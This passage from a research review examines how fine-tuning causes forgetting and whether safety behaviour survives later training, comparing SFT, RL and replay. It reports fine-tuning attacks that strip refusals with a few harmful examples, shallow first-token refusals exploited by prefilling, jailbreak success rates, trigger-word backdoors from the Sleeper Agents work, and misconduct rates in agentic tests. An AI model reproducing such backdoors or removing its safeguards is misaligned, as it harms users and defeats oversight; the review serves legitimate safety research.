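| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

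Some of this loss is probably suppression. On a test of general chat, a judge preferred the original Llama 8B's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This fell to zero after SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, but was 42.0% after RL on the same puzzles. A few epochs of SFT on puzzles are unlikely to have erased the model's ability to hold a conversation, and it may have started to treat every request as a puzzle.

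Chen and colleagues' RL normally included a penalty on the KL divergence of the model in training from the starting model, which might have explained why the model stayed close to where it started. Removing the penalty made little difference, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, learned less than those trained with the original one but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from on-policy data, meaning answers that the current version of the model writes.

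It matters whether the answers come from the current model or an earlier version of it. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.3 after RL. The first case in the three-answer example, which this setup resembles, would suggest a fairly small loss.

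A likely reason is that a few samples don't fully represent the model's probability distribution. The example assumes that training reproduces the model's own proportions of A and B, but the real dataset had at most five answers to each prompt. Repeated training on them makes those exact wordings more and more probable, even where the model would usually have written something else. When the same small Llama model learned to follow instructions, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a divergence of 52.4 from the starting model, compared with 2.6 for RL (with the starting model as the first argument of the divergence).

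Generating new answers at every step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried generating them once per epoch. Two Qwen models trained this way learned about as much as, or more than, they did from SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL did. Both methods need a way to check answers and a model that already succeeds some of the time. If the model in the three-answer example had never produced A or B, it would have had nothing to learn from.

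### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Learning from its own answers helps a model keep its old abilities, although a standard argument implies the opposite. The argument concerns the divergence between the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and an ideal target, $\pi^*$, that has both the old abilities and the new one, rather than the divergence from the starting model. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

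SFT puts the target first in the KL divergence, which heavily penalizes the model for missing any mode, or cluster of likely answers. The model therefore spreads out to cover them all, which makes SFT *mode-covering*. RL puts the model first, so the model can settle on one mode and leave out the others, which makes RL *mode-seeking*. By this reasoning, RL rather than SFT should abandon old abilities.

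Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting on a number line, with one bell curve for the old abilities and another for the new task. When the model was also a single bell curve, the standard argument held. By the time the model's overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old abilities had fallen by 0.64 with the target first and by 0.70 with the model first.

The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one already near the old abilities and one free to move. Training with the target first, on samples from the new task, reduced the overlap with the old abilities by 0.12. Training on those samples raises probability in the new region, and it can do so by taking weight from the old curve. Training with the model first moved the free curve to the new task and left the other nearly where it was, because the model's samples from the old region were already about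 right. The researchers think that language models are more like this second case, since they already produce many kinds of answer. However, the simulated RL also caused forgetting when the new task lay further from where the free curve began.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-curve model mathematically. When the training data come only from the new task, SFT reduces the weight on the old curve to zero, even though the model could represent both curves perfectly. If a fraction of the data comes from the old task, the weight settles at exactly that fraction. The comparison with RL is somewhat uneven, because the analysis gives RL a target that already includes the old behaviour, while the new-task SFT data leave it out.

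Mode-seeking also can't fully explain the language model results. The derivation that links RL to the model-first divergence depends on the KL penalty, but RL caused about as little forgetting without the penalty. As in the simulation, though, training a model on its own samples puts little pressure on it to change what it already does well.

### Where the divergence fails as a predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor, again calculating the divergence with the starting model first. Its correlation with forgetting across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. RL had low divergence and little forgetting everywhere, but the pattern did not hold between the two kinds of SFT. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned general knowledge from the larger model's answers, it diverged about three times as much as when it learned from its own earlier answers (9.2 against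 3.0), but it forgot slightly less (11.9 points against 14.0).

The figure of 0.52 probably understates the relationship, because it pools tasks on which the divergence has very different scales. In the smallest Llama model, a divergence of 797 on Countdown went with a loss of 25.3 points, and a divergence of 39 on general knowledge with a loss of 34.6. Even so, the divergence is more useful for distinguishing RL from SFT than for ranking SFT datasets, and a developer choosing between datasets would want the ranking. *GFT* (2026) fits the same broad pattern, since in its experiments SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from the starting model and also damaged general reasoning most.

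A more basic objection is that the divergence describes only a model's outputs. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it on science questions. They searched for its *circuit*, the set of attention heads that produce its answers. They swapped in activations from altered questions, such as one with a different molecule, to learn which heads had to change for the answer to change.

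The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of those in the network. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 and included 68%. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs differed more from the original model's than the SFT model's did. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting and that preserved circuits may help explain what RL retains.

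This doesn't refute the behavioural account. The experiment put the original model first, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, but it used prompts from the old tasks, whereas their claim concerns prompts from the new one. The RL model was also the SFT model after further training, so the two methods didn't start from the same model. And the researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, so the same heads may not support common sense or programming. The study also tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, so it is a reason to measure more than outputs, but not yet strong evidence for a different cause.

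Measurements by Shenfeld and colleagues also suggest that RL disturbs a model's internals less than SFT does. They compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score where 1 means identical structure. RL models scored 0.94 against the original model, while SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. But in their toy task, internal change predicted forgetting much less well than output divergence did. The smaller internal change may therefore be another result of staying close to the original model's outputs, and not the reason old abilities survive.

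### The price of using the model's own words

RL isn't always an option, because a program can't easily check whether an answer reflects good values, and a developer may want to teach behaviour that the model would never produce by itself. The developer can instead have the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with their data on concern for animals and on self-preservation. GPT-4.1 drafted the answers, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote them to bring out the reasons.

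The original student answered about 73–74% of GPQA science questions correctly. Training on its own rewrites reduced this to 67–69%, while training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 reduced it to 57–60%. But GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly than the student's own did. Training on the student's own wording preserves its abilities partly because it requires less change, which also makes it less effective at teaching the traits.

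Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, preserved the science score about as well as the student's own rewrites did, so the teacher's strength didn't explain the forgetting. It also taught less concern for animals than GPT-4.1, at 1.65 against 2.03 on a five-point scale. The science score fell more when the teacher's text was less probable under the student, which fits the three-answer example. But improbability predicted forgetting poorly in the earlier experiments on imitated reasoning styles, so it can't be the only factor. The teachers differed clearly only on the science test, GPQA. The difference was unclear on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and all the versions got somewhat worse at mathematics.

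*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise attributes much of SFT's forgetting to a mismatch between teacher and student. Training on solutions written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The two students differ in more than model family, though, because the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned. The Qwen model trained by SFT also beat the RL models on GPQA, so forgetting was not inevitable.

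### Mixing in unrelated answers by the same model

A developer can keep the stronger examples and use replay to protect the model's abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on the data behind model spec midtraining, in which Claude answers questions in light of a philosophy of impermanence. They left out the documents and trained Qwen3-32B only on the 9,963 example answers. For replay, they added 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic prompts unrelated to the philosophy. The table gives GPQA accuracy and average misconduct in two agentic scenarios.

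| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers about the philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's replay | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's replay afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixed replay recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and kept almost all of the improvement in conduct. It also did better on both measures than Qwen's own answers about the philosophy. The order mattered a great deal. When the same kind of replay came after the other training, it restored the science score but undid the good conduct. This result comes from a separate series of runs, so its direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

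Much of the accuracy that replay recovered had been lost because the model didn't finish its answers. In a version that trained all the weights, Qwen gave a final answer to about 98% of the questions before learning from Claude's answers and about 71% after. Replay raised this to about 96%. The trained models also scored below the original model on the questions they did finish, so unfinished answers explain only part of the loss.

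Replay data written by another model did not prevent forgetting. When Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 generic prompts, the trained model scored 38.9% on GPQA and finished only 52.5% of its answers. In the matching run with Qwen's answers, it scored 71.7% and finished 99.0%. Misconduct was close to zero in both runs. This comparison used one seed and one outside model, so it doesn't show that every other model's answers would fail, but it is evidence against the idea that any extra general-purpose data would have prevented forgetting.

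The drawbacks are modest. The developer has to generate about 3,000 answers and train on 30% more examples, and misconduct rises by a point or two. The developer doesn't need old training data or a reward. It is less certain how much the replay protects ability, since GPQA was the only test of it. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test prompts that resemble the philosophy examples, and they point out that reasoning could still be worse on those.

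### Replay for a series of tasks

A model that learns one task after another must keep the specific skills from earlier tasks as well as its general skills. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) stores a small share of the prompts from earlier tasks but not their original answers. Before each new stage, the current model answers these prompts, a reward filters out the bad answers, and the rest go into the SFT data.

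In the hardest test, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a series of tasks without replay lowered its scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. The new method reduced this drop to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10% and to 2.29 points with a budget of 1%. Across three models, it led to 42–46% less forgetting than a tuned version of ordinary replay, which reuses the original answers.

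Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay in every case. The paper takes this as evidence that the method works because of on-policy sampling, and not only because of the quality of the answers. It seems better evidence that quality matters too, because a model that replays its own mistakes will learn them. The filter is therefore essential, but it is also the main burden. The developer has to keep old prompts, generate new answers as training proceeds and have a reward for every earlier task, which few developers have for tone or character.

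### Replay without any old data

Someone who fine-tunes a published model usually has none of its earlier training data, not even the prompts. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the model itself to generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a plausible user request. They collected 100,000 of these requests, assuming that they resemble those in the model's original training.

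Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B then each wrote three answers to every request. Each model scored all nine answers, and the answer with the best average score went into the dataset. This general-purpose data made up 83% of the final training mixture, and the rest was medical questions and answers.

Llama's average over four general tests was 39.00 before training on the synthesised data and 39.21 after it. Training on public datasets instead gave averages between 35.91 and 38.81. In a simpler version of the synthesis, Llama wrote one answer to each request, with no filtering, and the average was 38.81, the same as with the best public dataset. When Llama wrote several answers and picked the best itself, the average was 39.06, so the two outside models added only 0.15 points.

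Outside answers did no harm here, unlike Claude Sonnet's in the Qwen experiment. That may be because the learning rate was very low and the selected answers had to satisfy all three judges, including Llama. The low rate may also have prevented much of the forgetting by itself. Ding and Wang's main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the medical data alone, so it doesn't show how much forgetting there was to prevent. They tested one model, and their main results cover only general abilities, so those results don't show how much medicine it learned.

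The full method takes by far the most compute of the three kinds of replay. It requires 900,000 generated answers and 2.7 million scores from judges, and training then uses about five general examples for every medical one. The smaller version needs 100,000 generated answers and no judges, and it lost only 0.4 points.

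## Whether trained behaviour survives further training

Replay and low learning rates can protect abilities a model had before fine-tuning. The behaviour that fine-tuning taught is also at risk, because models are often trained further, either by their developers in later stages or by customers on their own data. Much of the early research on this problem examined refusals, which turned out to be easy to weaken by accident.

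### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on public datasets of ordinary requests and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a response scored 5, the most harmful.

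| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to the safety training, but more epochs didn't necessarily. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those topics less well.

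Deliberate attacks were far more effective. Ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on, raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why harmless data might have this effect. The model could be forgetting its safety training, or it could be learning to put helpfulness first because the assistant in the new data answers every request. Adding examples of refusals should help in either case, but it helped only partly. Adding 250 of them to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%, still well above the original 5.5%.

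### A refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed an explanation for this fragility. Safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the models' answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the KL divergence between this model and its base version (with the safety-trained model first) was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

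The first few tokens of an answer can be enough to prevent most harmful responses. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that people who begin by refusing usually don't go on to help, so safety training only had to make the model likely to begin that way.

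Neither stage of safety training teaches the model much beyond opening with a refusal. SFT examples don't include answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would come after one.

A hypothetical calculation shows why refusals are fragile when they depend on how the answer opens. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and otherwise gives a harmful answer 70% of the time. Its rate of harmful answers is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.7%. If later training reduces refusing openings to 60%, the rate rises to 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, even though the model behaves the same way after the opening. If the model had also learned to turn back after a bad start, so that only 5% of those answers ended up harmful, the rate would be 2%.

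A fine-tuning attack also changes the early tokens of a response fastest. A safety-trained model assigns very low probability to a compliant opening, so the loss and the gradient are largest there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They argue that the same weakness probably contributes to the loss of safety when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, though this analysis used harmful data.

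A fine-tuning loss that limits how much training can change the first few tokens of a model's answers helped refusals survive attacks through further training, but it only works if whoever does that training uses it. Training the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals improved protection against several attacks through the prompt.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports deeper effects from training in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training scored 9.0 on the paper's measure of how strongly harmful text is suppressed at tokens 20–100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged models also resisted prefilling attacks better, but a model that resists these attacks can still lose its refusals in later training.

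### A behaviour that outlasted safety training

Further training can also fail to remove unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour persisted through SFT, RL from human feedback and training designed specifically to remove it.

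The most plausible reason for the difference is that later training data without the trigger provides no direct evidence about how the model should behave when the trigger is present. In a small 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three made-up words, together with 100 ordinary refusals. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the three words and 63.3% of requests with them. The refusals were part of the same training run, so the experiment doesn't test whether the behaviour survives later training, but it shows that learning to refuse ordinary requests need not remove a triggered behaviour.

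An ordinary refusal has no such protection, because it depends on how the model begins its replies to normal chat prompts, and almost every later chat example affects those beginnings. But the comparison is only suggestive, since the two lines of research used different models and different kinds of later training. It also doesn't show what happens to behaviour that appears in unusual situations but has no special trigger.

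### Washing out good conduct

De la Fuente and Conmy further trained the two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained on the philosophy of impermanence, one with conversations alone and the other with documents and then conversations. For both, they used generic prompts unrelated to the philosophy, with answers and reasoning that the original Qwen3-32B had generated.

They measured how much of the improvement disappeared:

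$$\text{share lost} = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{trained}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average misconduct rate in two agentic scenarios for the original model, the trained model and the trained model after the generic training. If the original model misbehaves 40% of the time, training reduces this to 10%, and it rises to 25% after the generic training, the model has lost half of its improvement.

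At its worst point, the version trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, so it behaved almost as badly as the original. The version also trained on documents had lost 39%. During the same training, both versions recovered accuracy on GPQA science questions, so a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that the generic training was purely beneficial.

This result counts against a simple version of the trigger explanation, because training on the generic prompts brought the misconduct back even though they didn't resemble the agentic scenarios. Perhaps the good conduct depended on a general change in how the model reasoned and answered, rather than on anything specific to those scenarios. Training on the original model's own answers would then undo that change everywhere. This would also explain why the science score recovered, since learning from Claude's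 answers had moved the model away from its usual way of reasoning.

If so, this was a severe test, because the generic answers came from the model whose misconduct the earlier training had reduced, and training on them pulled the trained versions back towards that model's behaviour. Training on a customer's accounting data would pull the model in some other direction, and might do more or less harm to its conduct.

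The advantage of the documents is also uncertain. Each version had only one training run, and the figures of 88% and 39% come from the worst of several checkpoints, which tends to exaggerate a loss when measurements are noisy. De la Fuente and Conmy found such noise in one of their comparisons, where a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session. The gap between 88% and 39% is much larger in relative terms, and the researchers measured both versions under the same conditions, so its direction is more believable than its size. But the documents increased the amount of training on the philosophy as well as changing the kind, so a fairer control would have used the extra training for more conversations.

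Other runs varied one factor at a time. The same trained behaviour eroded more when the researchers continued training the existing LoRA adapter than when they merged that adapter into the model and trained a new one, or trained all the weights. Behaviour taught by LoRA survived about as well as behaviour taught by full-parameter training. Mixing the model's own answers into the original training helped the behaviour survive, though how much depended on which generic prompts the researchers used. Most of these runs also had a single seed.

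### Learning to be an agent

Customers often fine-tune a model to carry out tasks using tools. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested how this affects refusals. They trained models with SFT on harmless demonstrations of web browsing and of programming, then gave the models both ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows the results before and after training on web browsing.

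| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer of them. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused about 83% of the harmful tasks, which suggests that it mostly lacked the skill to carry them out. Training then made it more capable of harm without making it less willing to refuse. Even in Llama, lost refusals can explain at most 24 of the 38 points by which completed harmful tasks rose. Restoring the original refusals would therefore not be enough to fix the problem, and two of the models had hardly any to restore.

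The evidence of lost refusals was clearer after training on programming, when refusal rates fell in all five models tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 19.9% of harmful programming tasks before training and 3.2% afterwards, while the share it completed rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. GPT-4o-mini changed less, with refusals falling from 40.1% to 37.0% and completions rising from 30.1% to 42.0%.

Hahm and colleagues found that the opening tokens mattered here too. After web training, Llama was much more likely to begin its response to a harmful task with words that start the task. Forcing every response to begin with "I can't" made the trained model refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 22.4% to 10.3%.

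Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five candidates in each of 20 rounds, and the program scores each by how often it leads the agent to refuse harmful tasks and complete ordinary ones. On average, the best openings raised refusal rates by 68.3% for web tasks and 44.6% for programming, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8%.

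PING brought the refusals back with a few words, but this doesn't show that the original safety training had survived and was only suppressed. A similar opening made the Llama base model refuse in the 2024 experiment, and that model had never had safety training. PING may therefore be drawing on what the model learned about refusals in pretraining. It is also applied to a finished agent, so the developer would have to search for an opening again if further training changed how the agent responded.

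### Changing the loss instead of the data

A developer might hope to protect safety by replacing SFT's loss with another one. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives, using LoRA to train models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Besides ordinary SFT, they tested DPO, inoculation prompting, a KL penalty, training with control labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). As they define it, ORPO adds a comparison between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ to the SFT loss:

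$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two log probabilities into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The researchers then tried five jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around refusals. They report that the choice of training objective mattered little after 25,000–50,000 tokens. With more training, SFT and DPO made models increasingly vulnerable, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited this effect. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. The ORPO model scored much lower in mathematics, 60.0% against 73.5%,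 so inoculation prompting looks like the better choice.

The paper's averages don't support this account very well. Across all the jailbreaks and amounts of mathematics training, the average success rate was 8.5% for SFT, 6.8% for ORPO and between 9.1% and 11.5% for the other four methods. The KL penalty, which the paper's abstract recommends, had the highest rate. For the other three subjects, the averages were all between 10.8% and 12.4%, with differences within the margin of error. Averaging over short and long training could hide a difference that appears only after long training, but the paper's main graph of such a difference shows only one of the five jailbreaks.

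ORPO's advantage may also come from its data. It needs a rejected answer for every example, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe answers. The later training therefore continued to teach safety under ORPO, whereas SFT trained only on the task. DPO also used unsafe answers and did no better than SFT, so the extra data can't be enough on its own. The experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

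The training objectives differed more clearly on questionnaires about narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits. After 400,000–800,000 tokens, SFT models agreed with more statements expressing these traits than the original model, and inoculation prompting hardly reduced the effect. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. So a method can preserve one part of the original behaviour but not another, and developers have to decide in advance which parts to measure.

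### When later training has nothing to say

A later training stage sometimes leaves a behaviour unchanged because its data don't bear on that behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed during SFT and then preference optimisation, with DPO or one of two other algorithms. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They then calculated how much the average probability of each position changed during a stage.

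SFT changed these opinions early in training, and the direction of the change depended on the dataset. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

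Preference optimisation on a standard dataset had comparatively little effect. On immigration, the three algorithms lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 0.10–0.17. The paper calls such changes minimal, which seems to understate them. One algorithm, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than some of the shifts from SFT.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed nearly the same values. A simplified version of DPO shows why this matters. Suppose an answer consists of a position $s$ followed by some details $d$. Its log probability is then $\log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(d \mid x, s)$. DPO trains on the difference between the log probabilities of two answers, and if both take the same position, the first term cancels:

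$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \log \pi(d^+ \mid x, s) - \log \pi(d^- \mid x, s)$$

When paired answers take similar positions, the loss depends on which details the model prefers and does not directly train it to change its position. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers differed clearly in their values, preference optimisation did change the models' opinions, by amounts that depended on the algorithm. The opinions from SFT had survived the standard dataset because its pairs provided little training signal to change them.

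### Reinforcement learning as the later stage

The same question arises about RL, which now often follows SFT and can involve a lot of training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Claude Haiku-class model and ran RL on each.

| Version | Documents about Claude's constitution | Chat training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chats and tool use, mostly harmless |
| 2 | Yes | The same as version 1 |
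| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
| 4 | Yes | Questions about the model's values, with answers that follow the constitution |

The advantages from the documents and the better chat data persisted through RL, both in the agentic tests and in a broader audit of conduct. Version 1 also improved during RL but didn't catch up.

That is useful to a developer, because a good starting point evidently still helps after RL that trains the same behaviour. But this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was only a mild test of whether the effects of SFT survive. The design also can't show how well SFT survives by itself, because every model trained on the improved chat data had also been trained on documents.

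Google DeepMind found that Gemini scores much the same after SFT as after all its training. The researchers ran Gemini's production SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task, along with responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

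The similar scores could mean that the behaviour taught by SFT is very durable, or that the later stages contained little that affected it, just as standard preference data left most opinions unchanged. Later training may also have weakened some safe behaviour, which safety training then restored. To show that SFT resists later training, the researchers would have needed a later stage that pushed against the behaviour and failed to change it.

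One reader of the post suggested that Google's team might be bad at safety RL, in which case the result would reflect a weak later stage more than strong SFT. The comparison doesn't rule this out. Another reader asked how the models had scored after pretraining alone, since some of the safe behaviour might come from pretraining rather than SFT. The researchers warn against applying the result to other model families and say that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. For the current versions, it is still useful because it suggests that changes to the SFT data are likely to show up in the finished model.

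The harder case is extensive RL on other tasks, such as programming, with no reward for good conduct. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, working as an automated researcher, spent 60 hours looking for ways to improve the conduct of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether such gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks. This omission is important because developers normally go on training early versions of a model.

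De la Fuente and Conmy leave the same question open for both replay and documents. OpenAI's test of midtraining comes closest to answering it, and found no significant average effect on agentic conduct after RL on reasoning tasks. But the researchers used documents instead of example answers, and they compared the models' agentic conduct only after RL. The documents may have lost their effect during RL, or they may never have had much.
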